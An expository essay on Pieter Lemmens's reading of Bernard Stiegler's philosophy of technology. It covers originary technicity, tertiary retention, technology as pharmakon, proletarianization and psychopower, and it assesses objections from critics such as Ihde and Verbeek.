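# Pieter Lemmens's reading of Bernard Stiegler's pharmacology of technology

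## Humans as technical beings: the basis Lemmens takes from Stiegler

Pieter Lemmens is a Dutch philosopher of technology who teaches at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Much of his work interprets and extends that of Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher and pupil of Jacques Derrida. Stiegler held that human beings came into existence together with their tools and still depend on them for what they can remember, think and want. He used the word "technics" for all tools, techniques and technical systems, from flint to software. He argued that because people depend on technics so deeply, every technology is a pharmakon, a Greek word for both poison and remedy. Stiegler called the analysis of these two tendencies pharmacology, which Lemmens applies mainly to digital networks under present-day capitalism.

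Lemmens studied biology and philosophy in Nijmegen. In late 2005, while writing a dissertation on biotechnology and the human condition, he came across the English translation of the first volume of *Technics and Time*, Stiegler's main work, in his faculty's library. He found it difficult and partly blamed the translation, but by the next summer he was reading everything else Stiegler had published. Lemmens remarked in *Van de biomacht van de staat naar de psychomacht van de markt* (2009), an article on Stiegler's use of Michel Foucault, that few people in the Netherlands knew this work. He interviewed Stiegler in Paris in September 2010, and wrote a short introduction, *The Struggle for the Mind in Contemporary Capitalism* (2012), at the request of the editors of the magazine *Open*. In 2014 he published a Dutch translation of Stiegler's book of interviews with Élie During.

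### Originary technicity

Lemmens came to *Technics and Time* with a question that neither of his two subjects had answered, which was how the being that Martin Heidegger called Dasein could have descended from an animal. Heidegger used the word for the kind of being that humans are, one that lives in a world of meanings, takes over a past it did not make, and has to decide about its future knowing that it will die. He described this being at length but did not explain its descent. Evolutionary biology explains how the human animal evolved but has no term for Dasein. Lemmens had already found a hint of an answer in the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that Dasein came out of a technical evolution rather than a biological one, and he found the full argument in Stiegler.

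Stiegler's thesis of originary technicity is that humans had no complete nature before technology and came into being with it. He presents it through a myth that Plato tells in the *Protagoras*. The gods charge Epimetheus with equipping the animals. He hands out speed, strength, fur, claws and wings, and has nothing left for the humans. His brother Prometheus makes up for the mistake by stealing fire and the technical arts. Stiegler concludes that humans have no qualities of their own, and that everything they do have is artificial and compensates for a lack, which he calls the *défaut d'origine* (default of origin). As Lemmens puts it in his introduction, humans have no natural mode of existence and must keep inventing one.

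Read literally, the myth is misleading because its humans exist, naked and helpless, before they receive their tools. In the prehistory Stiegler relies on, that of the French palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, there was no period when humans lived without tools. Making a stone tool moves a function out of the body, because the tool's edge does the cutting that teeth did. The stone also keeps a trace of the gestures that shaped it. Stiegler calls this exteriorization. The opposite movement, interiorization, is the learning by which bodies and minds adjust to what they have made. In *Desire and Knowledge*, Stiegler describes how upright posture freed the hand from walking to make things, and how the cortex and flint tools then evolved together. He writes that neither steered the other, although technics gradually became the stronger influence on selection. Once the cortex had stabilized,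 technical and social change continued without its further evolution.

In *Bernard Stiegler on Agriculture as a Technical System* (2014), Lemmens writes that a new kind of inheritance distinguishes this process. Genes carry the memory of a species and a nervous system carries the memory of an individual, but most of what an individual animal learns dies with it. A flint tool outlives its maker and so passes individual experience on to the species. Stiegler calls this epiphylogenesis, from *epi-* for the individual's experience and *phylo-* for the species. A child born among tools inherits a past that it never lived. Heidegger had made such an inherited past, the "already-there", a basic feature of Dasein. Stiegler objects, in a passage that the philosopher Andrés Vaccari quotes, that Heidegger overlooked the material form in which this past reaches anyone. For Lemmens, this explains how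 an animal became Dasein, which happened as it began to live from memories that its predecessors had left in things.

Readers of Stiegler disagree about how far this separates humans from other animals. Lemmens treats external memory as unique to the human species. Gorny and Radman (2022), in *The Epiphylogenetic Turn and Architecture*, treat human evolution as one case of epiphylogenesis, a more general process, so the difference is only one of degree. Vaccari raises a more serious doubt. Drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, he argues that exceptional sociality made humans what they are and that technics came second. Lemmens finds it implausible that this sociality and its related cognitive skills developed without an intrinsic connection to a shared external memory. He may well be right, but that would show only that the two developed together, not that technics came first.

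### Three kinds of memory

Stiegler's account of memory starts from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it. Husserl noticed that when people hear the third note of a melody, the second is still part of what they hear; otherwise they would hear no interval and no tune. This holding of the just-past within the present is primary retention. When someone hears a song at a concert, primary retention joins the notes as they pass. Remembering the song the next morning is secondary retention, the recollection of something already over. A recording of the concert is a tertiary retention, a memory stored outside the body in an artefact.

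Stiegler's own contribution concerns how the three kinds of retention affect one another. Consciousness cannot keep everything that passes through it, so primary retention is a selection, guided by earlier memories. This is why a melody sounds different at the second hearing. Someone who listens to a recording of a concert they attended may notice a bass line they missed before. Since the performance has not changed, the difference must lie largely in the listener, in what the first hearing left behind. Live performances do not allow so clean a comparison, because no singer repeats a performance exactly. In a 2002 lecture, published in English as *Transcendental imagination in a thousand points* (2018), Stiegler traced this idea from the cinema back to Husserl's analysis and the invention of the phonograph. The recording, an object outside the mind, also shapes later perception, because each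 playing leaves memories that will guide what the listener picks out at the next concert.

Writers use the term "tertiary retention" more or less broadly. The media theorist Mark Hansen explains it as recorded memory, such as films, sound recordings and photographs. Stiegler also counts books, the web and the churinga, the sacred objects of Aboriginal Australians. Lemmens often uses the term for technical artefacts in general. His article on agriculture explains that every artefact keeps some trace of past experience, if only implicitly, so the term can cover them all. Writing and its successors differ in that they exist to keep such traces, and Stiegler calls them mnemotechniques.

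Mnemotechniques depend on what Stiegler calls grammatization, which he defines in *For a Neganthropology* as the breaking up of human flows into discrete units and their technical reproduction. An alphabet, for example, divides continuous speech into a couple of dozen letters that anyone can copy and recombine. Lemmens, who credits the term to the French linguist Sylvain Auroux, lists three phases: alphabetization, writing and digital networks. By "writing" he probably means printing, since an alphabet is already a kind of writing and he introduces the list by comparing the digital change with the inventions of writing and printing. Stiegler's own sequence in *For a Neganthropology* runs from writing through the machine tool to the digital, so it includes workers' gestures as well as speech. Lemmens, a biologist, also extends the idea to genetic engineering, which he treats as a grammatization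 of life.

### General organology

If tools, bodies and communities made one another, no one can study any of them alone. Stiegler calls the study of all three together general organology. It covers the psychosomatic organs of a living being, such as the hand, the eye and the brain; technical organs, meaning artefacts and the systems they form; and social organizations, such as families, schools and legal systems. Its purpose is partly practical. In The Montreal Review's *Bernard Stiegler*, Stiegler explains that a water technology may serve an industrial society very well but destroy an economy in India, so a judgement about it has to consider all three levels.

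The relation among these organs is "transductive", a word Stiegler took from the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon for a relation that constitutes its own terms. A person can be a reader only if there are texts, and marks on a page are a text only for someone who can read them. Neither readers nor texts last long without some institution that teaches reading. Billiard balls, by contrast, exist before they collide and remain billiard balls afterwards. Simondon had similarly held that the individual and the group take shape only together. According to Lemmens, Stiegler added a third term, the technical milieu in which individual and group meet.

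A change in one kind of organ therefore disturbs the others. Stiegler takes from the historian Bertrand Gille the observation that technologies form systems, and that when a new system arrives, the institutions built around the old one no longer fit. Stiegler divides what follows into two moments. In the first, the new technique suspends established skills and customs. In the second, if things go well, people build a new way of life on it.

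Both men return to the case of alphabetic writing in Greece. Oral poets preserved long epics through metre, stock phrases and regular performance. The alphabet, a technical organ, took over much of this work and so altered the psychosomatic organs. A reader can go back to a written sentence, set it beside another and notice that the two conflict. Lemmens relies on the scholars Eric Havelock, Walter Ong and Jack Goody for the effect of this on Greek habits of mind, and he follows Maryanne Wolf, who studies the reading brain, in holding that literacy also reorganized the brain. Social organization changed too, because citizens could consult written laws and people had to be taught to read and write. Lemmens reports that Stiegler traces the discipline by which schools form attention back to the Greek *skholè*. On Stiegler's account, philosophy began as an attempt to make writing a therapy for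 the soul, in response to the shock writing had caused.

The Greeks took their letters from the Phoenicians, who left nothing like Plato's dialogues, so the example does not show that the alphabet produced Greek philosophy. Lemmens can accept this, since he insists that a technology conditions what people can do without determining it, and that much depends on how a society takes it up. Yet he also grants the technical organs a certain primacy because, he argues, innovation starts the whole process. It is not obvious how one term in a relation can have primacy if every term depends on the others.

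### Technologies as conditions of thought

Lemmens sums up his interpretation by saying that Stiegler did to Heidegger what Marx did to Hegel, a comparison he admits is simplistic. Marx kept Hegel's idea that history moves through conflict but replaced spirit with material production. Stiegler, as Lemmens reads him, keeps Heidegger's history of the ways people have understood the world but treats technical objects as its basis.

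The argument for this starts from Heidegger's claim, which Lemmens accepts, that people never encounter bare things. They encounter a thing as a hammer, an idol or a raw material, which requires a prior understanding of what it is for anything to be. Since Kant, philosophers have called such prior conditions of experience transcendental, and the things found within experience empirical. Heidegger applied this distinction to technology. He thought modern machinery depends on one particular understanding of being, which he called *Gestell*, or enframing, in which everything appears as stock to calculate and use. In his view, the machinery never produces this understanding.

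Lemmens follows Stiegler in holding that the influence runs both ways. To take a thing as something, a being must get some distance from its immediate state and draw on meanings that it shares with others and mostly did not invent. These meanings survive only if something outside the individual body carries them. The openness to the world that Heidegger regarded as a gift of being therefore has technical conditions.

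An artefact is an ordinary empirical object, made by somebody at a certain time and partly by accident. But once people have interiorized it, it also becomes a condition of their experience, because it helps to fix what they can remember, compare and expect. Lemmens describes it as an a priori that arises a posteriori, meaning a condition of experience that itself has a history. He argues that Heidegger's successive epochs of being therefore rest on changes of technical system and on how societies adopted them. It also follows that the conditions of thought are still changing. Digital networks are now altering reason itself, and Lemmens wants philosophy to respond with a new critique of reason, much as Kant did in his time.

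The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since nobody has explained how geometry, law or the study of history could last without external memory. The second half needs more support. Even if thought cannot do without artefacts, they may not set the horizon within which things make sense, because a necessary condition need not be the leading one. To close the gap, Lemmens argues that technology as a whole has a dynamic of its own. He cites Gille on how technical systems constrain their parts, and Leroi-Gourhan on technical tendencies that recur across unconnected cultures. From Simondon he takes the idea of concretization, in which the parts of a machine come to share functions, as when an engine's cooling fins also stiffen its cylinder. On this view, the engineer helps along a development that nobody freely invents. Stiegler adds that exteriorization keeps outpacing the societies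 that have to live with it. Lemmens defends this as "Technology with a capital T", a phrase his opponents coined as a reproach.

### The dispute with the empirical turn

Those opponents belong to what the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis in 2001 called the empirical turn. Its best-known representative is the American Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, a school that studies how particular devices shape their users' relation to the world. Another is Peter-Paul Verbeek, who wrote a commentary on Lemmens in 2015. These philosophers object that Heidegger's generation explained machines by something behind them, treated Technology as a single force on a single path, and hardly looked at what people do with actual devices. Ihde argues that the ways people use a device show that it has no fixed character, which he calls multistability. People in New Guinea have worn sardine tins on their heads,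 for example, and a hand axe can serve as a weapon. When he met Stiegler in Nijmegen in January 2018, at Lemmens's invitation, Ihde kept returning to the example of people stabbing one another with pens and pencils. He holds that philosophers should study such cases and give up the search for transcendental conditions.

Lemmens, Jochem Zwier and Vincent Blok call the results of the case studies original and valuable in the abstract of their 2016 article (reproduced on PhilPeople), but they argue that postphenomenology gives up a properly phenomenological kind of questioning. Lemmens's main reply is that the objection applies to Heidegger but not to Stiegler, because for Stiegler the conditions of experience are the concrete devices themselves, not something behind them. Studying devices without asking how they condition experience therefore leaves out half of the subject.

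Lemmens also thinks that multistability proves little. In his view, the sardine tin could become a hat because it entered a culture with an entirely different understanding of things, whereas smartphones bring much of their world with them. Practically all of them run on one of two operating systems, over the same protocols, and he thinks uses are growing more alike across the planet as a result. When the philosopher Kirk Besmer objected that this was a reductive picture of multistability, Lemmens answered that he had never meant to deny the phenomenon, only to insist that technical systems limit it and that industry narrows the limits. But his claim that uses are growing more alike is empirical, and he supports it with facts about infrastructure rather than comparisons of use. People in Lagos and Leiden could have the same operating system and still have different habits, and postphenomenologists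 are better placed than Lemmens to find out whether they do.

Other critics share Lemmens's dissatisfaction with the empirical turn but do not accept his alternative. In *Earth, Technology, Language*, Coeckelbergh (2021) finds the turn to artefacts fruitful but thinks it neglected language and the social side of technology use. Alberto Romele goes further and argues that language, images and society are transcendental conditions of technology, as much as technology is a transcendental condition itself. Lemmens replies that a technical milieu has always supported all three and keeps changing the conditions under which they operate. But in his 2014 article he called language and technology equally original dimensions of one process of exteriorization, and the transductive relations in general organology suggest that technology also depends on language, images and society.

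Lemmens concedes that Stiegler's position seems reductionist, but he still puts technology first because he believes that technical changes consistently come before psychic and social ones. Even his favourite example, the Greek alphabet, doesn't fit this order neatly. The Greeks got their letters through dealings with Phoenician traders, so a social relation already existed when the new technique arrived.

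## Technology as poison and remedy

The word pharmakon came to Stiegler from a debate about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus writing as a pharmakon, by which he means a remedy, for memory and wisdom. The king answers that people who can rely on written marks will stop exercising their memory, so writing will make them forgetful even as it reminds them of things. He adds that they will seem wise because they will have read a great deal without a teacher. Socrates prefers conversation, in which, he says, a teacher writes in the soul of the learner.

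In "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968), Derrida points out that translating *pharmakon* as "remedy" hides its other meaning, "poison". Plato wants to keep good memory inside the soul and writing outside it, yet he describes good memory as another kind of writing. Derrida concludes that living memory already works through signs, and that nobody can return to thought without them.

In his interview in The Montreal Review, Stiegler called this essay magnificent but insufficient. He agreed that conversation offers no escape from the limits of writing, but he found nothing positive about the pharmakon in Derrida. For him, the decisive question was how to turn a poison into a remedy. He also applied the term pharmakon to all technics, and thought the *Protagoras*, with its story of stolen fire, showed the ambivalence more clearly than the *Phaedrus*. Fire makes civilized life possible but can also burn down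 a city. Stiegler recalled developing the idea in the early 2000s, when he directed the music research institute IRCAM in Paris. He first used the word in his books in 2006.

Wark and Soncul (2022), in *A Media-Theoretical Armamentarium*, name Plato, Derrida and Stiegler as the main points of reference for media theorists who use the concept, and offer an alternative genealogy. The argument about memory in the usual lineage still influences Lemmens. He worries most about the poison King Thamus feared, which is people losing a capacity because something else now does the work.

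### The argument from lack

Lemmens bases the concept on originary technicity. Humans lack a nature of their own, and whatever makes up for this lies outside them. Other people made it, it can break or change, and nobody fully controls it. Lemmens calls this condition heteronomy, or living under a law that is not one's own. People gain whatever autonomy they have by learning to use a technology so well that it becomes part of them, but they never absorb it completely, so no technology is only curative. Following Stiegler, Lemmens adds that each compensation makes the original lack larger and more complicated. A city with electric light, for example, needs power stations and people to run them, and a power cut can paralyse it.

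The argument also implies that no technology is only a poison. If humans have no nature to fall back on, any recovery from the effects of a technology must itself be technical. Stiegler refused to call even the atomic bomb bad in itself.

The step from dependence to toxicity is weak. People who wear glasses depend on them, but it is hard to see how the glasses harm them. Lemmens could answer that "toxic" here includes heteronomy as such, since he lists it among the toxic effects of technology, along with the loss of knowledge and of individuality. That would save the conclusion, but "toxic" would then apply to glasses as well as heroin. The argument establishes that every technology exposes its users to something they do not control, but not whether a particular technology does them serious harm.

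### Tools, ambivalence and multistability

In The Montreal Review, Stiegler uses "tool" to refer to an object and "pharmakon" to refer to a relationship. A hammer may be just a device to an unskilled labourer, but years of working with one change a mason's body and mind. The common view that a technology is a neutral tool, good or bad according to its use, assumes that the user stays the same whatever tool they pick up. Stiegler first understood this relationship through musicians. In 1979 he was listening to a live radio broadcast from the Salle Pleyel in Paris, where the pianist Arturo Benedetti Michelangeli was to play Debussy. Michelangeli sat in silence for a minute or two, said that his piano was cold, and left. The journalists called him a diva, but Stiegler thought the piano was part of Michelangeli.

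The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg also rejects the view that technology is neutral. He holds that technologies are ambivalent because their designs embody social interests, and that people could redesign them democratically. Milberry, who follows Feenberg and wrote one of the two commentaries on Lemmens's essay about the digital pharmakon, assumed that Lemmens had taken the idea of ambivalence from Feenberg. Lemmens replied that he had taken it from Stiegler. He sees affinities between Feenberg and Stiegler, but thinks Feenberg lacks an account of the human being that explains why technologies are always ambivalent. If the harm comes from the interests built into a design, a better design might remove it, whereas on Stiegler's account even the best design would leave users dependent.

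Ihde's multistability comes closer to the idea of the pharmakon, and Lemmens has said that the two resonate. But a list of a technology's uses does not show which of them leave people more capable, and a single use can be both poison and remedy. Morphine, for example, relieves a patient's pain but also builds up tolerance. Lemmens returned to the comparison in a 2022 commentary on an article by Marco Pavanini. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he critically extends Pavanini's comparison by concentrating on the pharmacological side of Stiegler's organology and on its late restatement in terms of entropy. This focus is sensible because both ideas let Stiegler rank uses as better or worse, which multistability alone does not.

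### Why the therapy never ends

Milberry and the other commentator, Verbeek, both took Stiegler's approach to be dialectical. Lemmens tried to correct them in his reply, *Love and Realism* (2017). He suspects that Verbeek thinks of dialectic only as the struggle between labour and capital. In Hegel and Marx, dialectic first of all describes human history as a process of exteriorization. Hegel's spirit externalizes itself and then takes back what it has made, while Marx's humans produce themselves through their tools and machines. Conflicts along the way end in what Hegel called *Aufhebung*, or sublation, in which a later stage cancels a contradiction and preserves what was worth keeping in it.

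Stiegler also starts from exteriorization. According to Lemmens, he disagrees with Marx because Marx still treated technologies as means under the command of a human subject. For Marx, their power to enslave comes from the social relations of production, and people who changed those relations could make the machines fully their own. Stiegler holds that technologies constitute the subject, so there is no subject apart from them who could take them back entirely. Even in a just society and after long practice, the subject would depend on something external, and this dependence is what remains of the poison. Interiorization is never complete and sublation never happens, so people have to keep up the therapy for as long as they use the technology.

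In Lemmens's reading, Stiegler follows Nietzsche in holding that antagonistic tendencies combine with each other and that neither can exist alone. This differs from a dialectic, in which two sides oppose each other until something resolves the conflict. It is also why Lemmens hesitates over Verbeek's phrase "the struggle between humanity and technology", since technology makes people what they are as well as undoing them.

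One consequence is that ending capitalism, which Lemmens wants and Stiegler does not, would not make technology harmless. The argument is valid if one accepts that technology constitutes the subject, but it rules out less than Lemmens suggests. Theodor Adorno, in *Negative Dialectics* (1966), defended a dialectic that does not end in reconciliation. Verbeek could call Stiegler dialectical in that sense without conflicting with the point about sublation.

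### Adoption and adaptation

If people can never be rid of the poison, how they live with it matters. Stiegler distinguishes adoption, which means taking up a technology through practices of one's own, from adaptation. In everyday English, a company adopts a technology when it buys and installs it, but Stiegler would often call that adaptation, because the staff may only be adjusting to the system's requirements. In The Montreal Review, he gives the example of morphine, which an experienced person can use against pain, in the right dose and for a short time, while someone without that experience may become addicted.

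People can adopt something while still depending on it. Stiegler takes an example from the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who wrote about the small child's attachment to a teddy bear. Stiegler calls this attachment an addiction, but a good and necessary one. A "good enough mother" lets the child have the bear and can tell when it is time to leave it behind. In Stiegler's view, she already practises pharmacology. He describes the aim as adopting one's heteronomy, since complete autonomy is impossible.

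Adoption also takes time. Stiegler contrasts alcohol, which by his account spread through America over centuries, with smartphones, which changed daily life across the world within a few years. By the time people have partly understood one addictive app, the next is on the market, and this speed pushes them towards adaptation rather than adoption.

Therapy in Stiegler's sense depends on social conditions as well as personal self-control. Stiegler admired the ancient exercises of reading and writing through which, as Michel Foucault showed, Stoics such as Seneca cared for themselves. But such exercises need teachers, leisure and shared habits, to which people have unequal access. Stiegler remarked that some people have to work in call centres while the rich have assistants to answer their e-mail, although he added that many of his wealthy friends could not stop using their smartphones. A person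 can put their phone in a drawer at night but cannot alone change the software their employer requires or a platform's business model, which is why pharmacology leads Lemmens to politics.

In an exchange with Lemmens, Milberry argued that a change in values, towards more love, should come before any redesign of digital technologies. Lemmens agreed that love, including the social kind that Aristotle called *philia*, is key to a better society. But he objected that the present system damages people's capacity for love, and that good Marxists should first look at the conditions under which love is produced or destroyed. His reply is fair, but it leaves a difficulty, because the people who would have to change those conditions are the ones whose capacity for love and attention has suffered.

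### The case of cognitive enhancement

Lemmens applied the concept outside digital networks in an article on technologies that may improve thinking. The usual definition of cognitive enhancement, which Lindebaum (2022) quotes from Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, covers interventions that improve cognition other than by repairing a defect. The standard candidates are stimulant drugs, magnetic brain stimulation, brain-computer interfaces and genetic modification. According to the overview *Cognitive Enhancement*, supporters cite productivity and autonomy, and opponents cite health risks and social expectations, often without real-world evidence for their claims about human welfare.

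Lemmens (2015), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Anthropotechnological Change*, argues that both camps in the enhancement debate disregard the technical origin of humans. Defining enhancement as improvement rather than repair presupposes a normal mind that exists before anyone intervenes. If literate people already owe much of their memory and reasoning to writing, that normal mind is partly a technical product, and a pill is another in a long series of changes to it.

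Lemmens considers the new technologies typically interiorizing, meaning that they work inside the body, as a drug or an implant does, rather than moving a function out of it, as a notebook does. He expects this to reshape the relations among bodies, technical systems and institutions. If an office worker uses a stimulant to keep up with a stream of messages, a bioethicist will ask whether the drug is safe, whether the worker chose it freely and whether colleagues who refuse it will suffer. An organologist would also ask what the messaging system does to attention, and why the employer organizes work around it. They may find that the drug adapts the worker's brain to the system, and that the worker could become more productive while losing the ability to direct their own attention. Lemmens calls the general danger cognitive proletarianization, and thinks it crucial because enhancement mostly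 develops under cognitive capitalism.

He proposes guidelines for a positive pharmacology rather than concluding that people should reject these technologies. He suggests treating them as technologies of the self, Foucault's term for the practices by which people work on themselves. The same stimulant could help someone who takes it for a limited time within a discipline of study they have chosen, though how often that happens is an empirical question.

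The analysis adds to the usual debate, which already covers social pressure, a reason to examine the working environment and the drug together and to ask which abilities users keep when they stop. In *The Psychopolitics of Cognitive Enhancement*, Imanaka (2022) raises a related worry using Byung-Chul Han's account of power under neoliberalism rather than Stiegler's vocabulary. She argues that unequal access increases the autonomy of some at the expense of others and so degrades collective autonomy. Much of the political criticism therefore does not depend on Stiegler's pharmacology.

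### Is the idea trivial?

If the theory of the pharmakon claims only that technologies have good and bad effects, it is true but uninteresting, because everyone knows this already. Stiegler invites this suspicion by saying that everything can be a pharmakon, since a term that applies to everything does not distinguish one thing from another. His examples include a husband or wife, and Marx's theory once it hardens into an ideology.

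In their interview with Stiegler in The Montreal Review, Felix Heidenreich and Florian Weber-Stein compared the mass use of khat, a stimulant plant, in Somalia today with chamber music in nineteenth-century Austria, and caffeine with heroin. They suggested that something in the substances themselves must make one more dangerous than the other. Stiegler answered that there can be no ontology of pharmaka, because their effects depend on circumstances, and said he doubted that bebop would have been possible without heroin.

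That answer is unconvincing, because an effect can depend on both a relationship and the properties of the thing. Sugar needs something to dissolve in, but it dissolves in water and sand does not. Heroin is more dangerous than caffeine in almost any circumstances in which people take them. Lemmens himself cannot fully agree with Stiegler. He argues against Ihde that digital devices narrow the uses people make of them, and against Verbeek that certain general characteristics of digital networks suit them to a post-capitalist economy. Both claims are about the properties of these technologies, and his version of pharmacology is better for including them.

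The interviewers also said that adoption and adaptation are often hard to tell apart. If analysts apply the labels afterwards, calling good outcomes adoption and bad ones adaptation, no result could count against the theory. Stiegler replied that one has to proceed case by case, without a general framework that supplies the answers, and that nobody will ever be able to prove what really helps. But he offered knowledge as a criterion, including practical know-how such as cooking or bringing up children. People have made something a remedy if living with it has made them more knowledgeable and skilful.

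The best defence builds on that criterion and separates the general thesis from its applications. The thesis that every technology is a pharmakon is a starting assumption that no experiment will refute, but it still excludes some views people hold, for example that a technology can be an unmixed benefit, that abstaining from technology would restore a healthier human nature, or that machines will do no harm after the right revolution. The applications can be tested, because someone who claims that a technology is toxic has to name the capacity that people lose. Others can then check whether users have less of it than before and whether a different practice with the same technology preserves it. The objection does hold against analysts who say only that a technology is ambivalent.

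The concept supports the general expectation that a new technology will disturb some established skill or institution, that people will need new practices to live well with it, and that this will be harder the faster it arrives. It cannot be used to predict which tendency will prevail, how strong the effects will be or when they will appear. Lemmens went further in a 2014 article on open-source biotechnology. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he wrote that innovations always disrupt existing practices first and that the social system always appropriates them afterwards. He has since reported Stiegler's concern that technical change now seems to frustrate any collective adoption. If Stiegler is right, the prediction that the social system always appropriates innovations has failed.

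### Entropy and the Neganthropocene

In his later work Stiegler restated pharmacology in terms from physics. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out and lost their differences, and is often explained as disorder. In an isolated system it never decreases. A living being lowers its entropy or keeps it low for a time by taking in food or light and giving off heat and waste, which raises the entropy around it. Erwin Schrödinger described this as feeding on negative entropy, or negentropy. Stiegler says in The Montreal Review that toxicity is entropy and that knowledge produces negentropy. His example is the brain of a heroin addict, which loses the capacity to make its own substances and becomes less complex.

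Stiegler applied his pharmacology to the whole planet in his account of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which humans have become a force that shapes the Earth. *Reframing the Technosphere* (Lemmens and Hui 2017) opens with a public debate on the Anthropocene between Stiegler and Sloterdijk, held in Nijmegen in June 2016. In the abstract of *Expanding the Noosphere and Re-elevating the Anthropos* (2024), on PhilPeople, Lemmens summarizes Stiegler's view that the worldwide spread of what Heidegger called enframing sets off an avalanche of entropy that threatens human survival. On this view, people could avoid catastrophe only by turning the technosphere, the technical system of the whole planet, from destructive to constructive. Stiegler calls the epoch that would follow the Neganthropocene, a pun on negentropy and *anthropos*, the Greek for human being.

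Lemmens uses Stiegler's work to criticize Earth scientists such as Peter Haff, who proposed the term technosphere for a system that operates by its own dynamics and that no one leads. Lemmens welcomes this idea because it undermines the belief that humans control technology. But in the conference talk *From Geocide to Geocare*, Lemmens (2020) objects that such naturalistic accounts leave out the system's noetic and libidinal character, meaning its dependence on what people think and desire. Because the technosphere runs partly on consumers' wants, Lemmens links the exhaustion of fossil fuels to what Stiegler saw as an exhaustion of desire under consumer capitalism, and he thinks people cannot repair the first without repairing the second.

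In *Thermodynamics of the Technosphere* (2021), Lemmens also uses Earth science to extend Stiegler's account. He accepts Stiegler's criticism that Heidegger never considered entropy, but suggests that Stiegler's own account would benefit from a broader setting. He turns to Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan's gradient theory. A gradient is a difference in temperature, pressure or chemical concentration, and on their theory organized systems arise because they help to even out such differences. A tornado, for example, is highly ordered, and it reduces a difference in the atmosphere faster than still air would. Life does something similar with the energy of sunlight. Lemmens connects this with what the biochemist Jeffrey Wicken called a thermodynamic imperative.

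Lemmens presents this as an enrichment, but it makes Stiegler's contrast harder to maintain. If ordered systems exist partly because they increase entropy elsewhere, then a more ordered technosphere could dissipate more energy, and "negentropic" cannot simply mean good. Haukedal and Mylonas (2024), in *Entropy and Negativity*, similarly deny that entropy is the same as disorganization, and argue that it can be a local source of creativity. Basile, in *How the Other Half-Lives*, criticizes Stiegler on a different ground. He sees the attempt to define a negentropy specific to humans as a return to metaphysical humanism, the belief that something essential sets humans apart from other living things.

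The restatement also seems to offer a measure of toxicity but does not provide one. Physicists can calculate the entropy of a gas, but Stiegler gives no way to calculate that of a distracted mind or an impoverished culture, so in those cases the word remains an analogy. Earth science does bring in real quantities, such as the electricity a data centre consumes and the heat it gives off, but these figures would be the same whether the centre's users were gaining or losing skills.

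## Proletarianization: how people lose knowledge to technical systems

Stiegler uses the term proletarianization for the loss of knowledge that follows when people transfer it to machines or systems and stop practising it. The loss of memory that King Thamus feared writing would cause is an example. In ordinary usage a proletarian is someone who owns no land or workshop and has to live on wages, but in Stiegler's sense a well-paid banker can be one.

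### Making, living and thinking

The first kind of knowledge at risk is *savoir-faire*, knowing how to make or do things. A handloom weaver knew how tight to keep the thread and what to do when it broke. Engineers built the weaver's movements into the power loom, so the person who tended it needed to know much less about weaving. Stiegler associates this loss with the nineteenth century.

In the twentieth century, proletarianization spread to consumers, who lost *savoir-vivre*, knowing how to live. As Lemmens (2011) explains in *‘This System Does Not Produce Pleasure Anymore’*, his interview with Stiegler, corporations replaced people's own ways of life with standardized "lifestyles", relieving them of the burden and responsibility of shaping their lives. A family that cooks, for instance, knows recipes, but also when to eat together, whom to invite and what to serve on a feast day. If it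 switches to ready meals in front of the television, it may forget all of this.

The third kind of knowledge lost is theoretical, or knowing how to think. Stiegler's example is Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2006 and told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his understanding of markets. Stiegler took this as a sign that even the people in charge had left their judgement to automated calculations they could no longer explain. A simpler explanation is that Greenspan was wrong to believe that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders, and he could make that mistake without having lost the ability to theorize.

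### The difference from Marx

Marx recognized that workers lose skills to machines. In *Capital* he writes that the craftsman makes use of a tool while the factory worker serves a machine, and in the *Communist Manifesto* he and Engels say that small tradespeople sink into the proletariat partly because new methods of production make their skills worthless. But for Marx, proletarians are people who own no means of production and so have to sell their labour power. Their loss of skill matters mainly because it makes them cheaper to hire and easier to replace.

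According to Lemmens, Stiegler follows Simondon in treating the loss of know-how as the essence of proletarianization. Workers who owned their factory could therefore still be proletarians if they only minded its machines. Stiegler also considers proletarianization much older than capitalism. He told Lemmens that it began with humankind, because the earliest tools already moved knowledge out of the body, and that Plato was the first to think about it. Grammatization makes proletarianization possible because it allows a machine to repeat a worker's gestures. The title of an article in *Radical Philosophy*, *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, sums up the contrast with Marx.

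Lemmens is less willing than Stiegler to excuse capitalism. In the interview, he asked whether capital or technics was causing the present disorientation. Stiegler answered that every society needs institutions to help people take up new technologies. His examples were the Greek schools, the reformed churches for Protestants who read the Bible for themselves, and French public education after the Revolution. From 1979, he said, Margaret Thatcher and then Ronald Reagan gave this task to the market. When Lemmens objected that the neoliberal state is strong in some respects, Stiegler replied that it is strong only as a police and military force. Lemmens added that it also trains citizens to compete and adapt to the market. Stiegler accepted this but said he was concerned with the state's goals, not its traits.

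By accepting the point, Stiegler weakened his claim that the market had taken over, since schools and job centres that teach people to market themselves are also public institutions. The date is a problem for him too, because if consumers had been losing their knowledge of how to live for most of the twentieth century, public institutions had failed to prevent it long before Thatcher took office.

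### From biopower to psychopower

Lemmens's 2009 article on Stiegler and Foucault gives an earlier date. Foucault used the term biopower for the power states exercised over bodies and populations, for example by drilling soldiers and pupils or managing public health. Lemmens reports Stiegler's argument that this describes a capitalism concerned mainly with production. By the 1920s American industry was making more than people bought, and companies turned to marketing and public relations, which Sigmund Freud's nephew Edward Bernays helped pioneer. Companies now needed consumers as much as workers, and to produce consumers they had to influence what people noticed and wanted.

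Stiegler calls this power over attention and desire "psychopower". The market exercises it, mostly through the mass media, whereas the state exercised biopower. He describes the time when people are conscious and available as a "metamarket", because a company that has someone's attention can use it to sell them anything.

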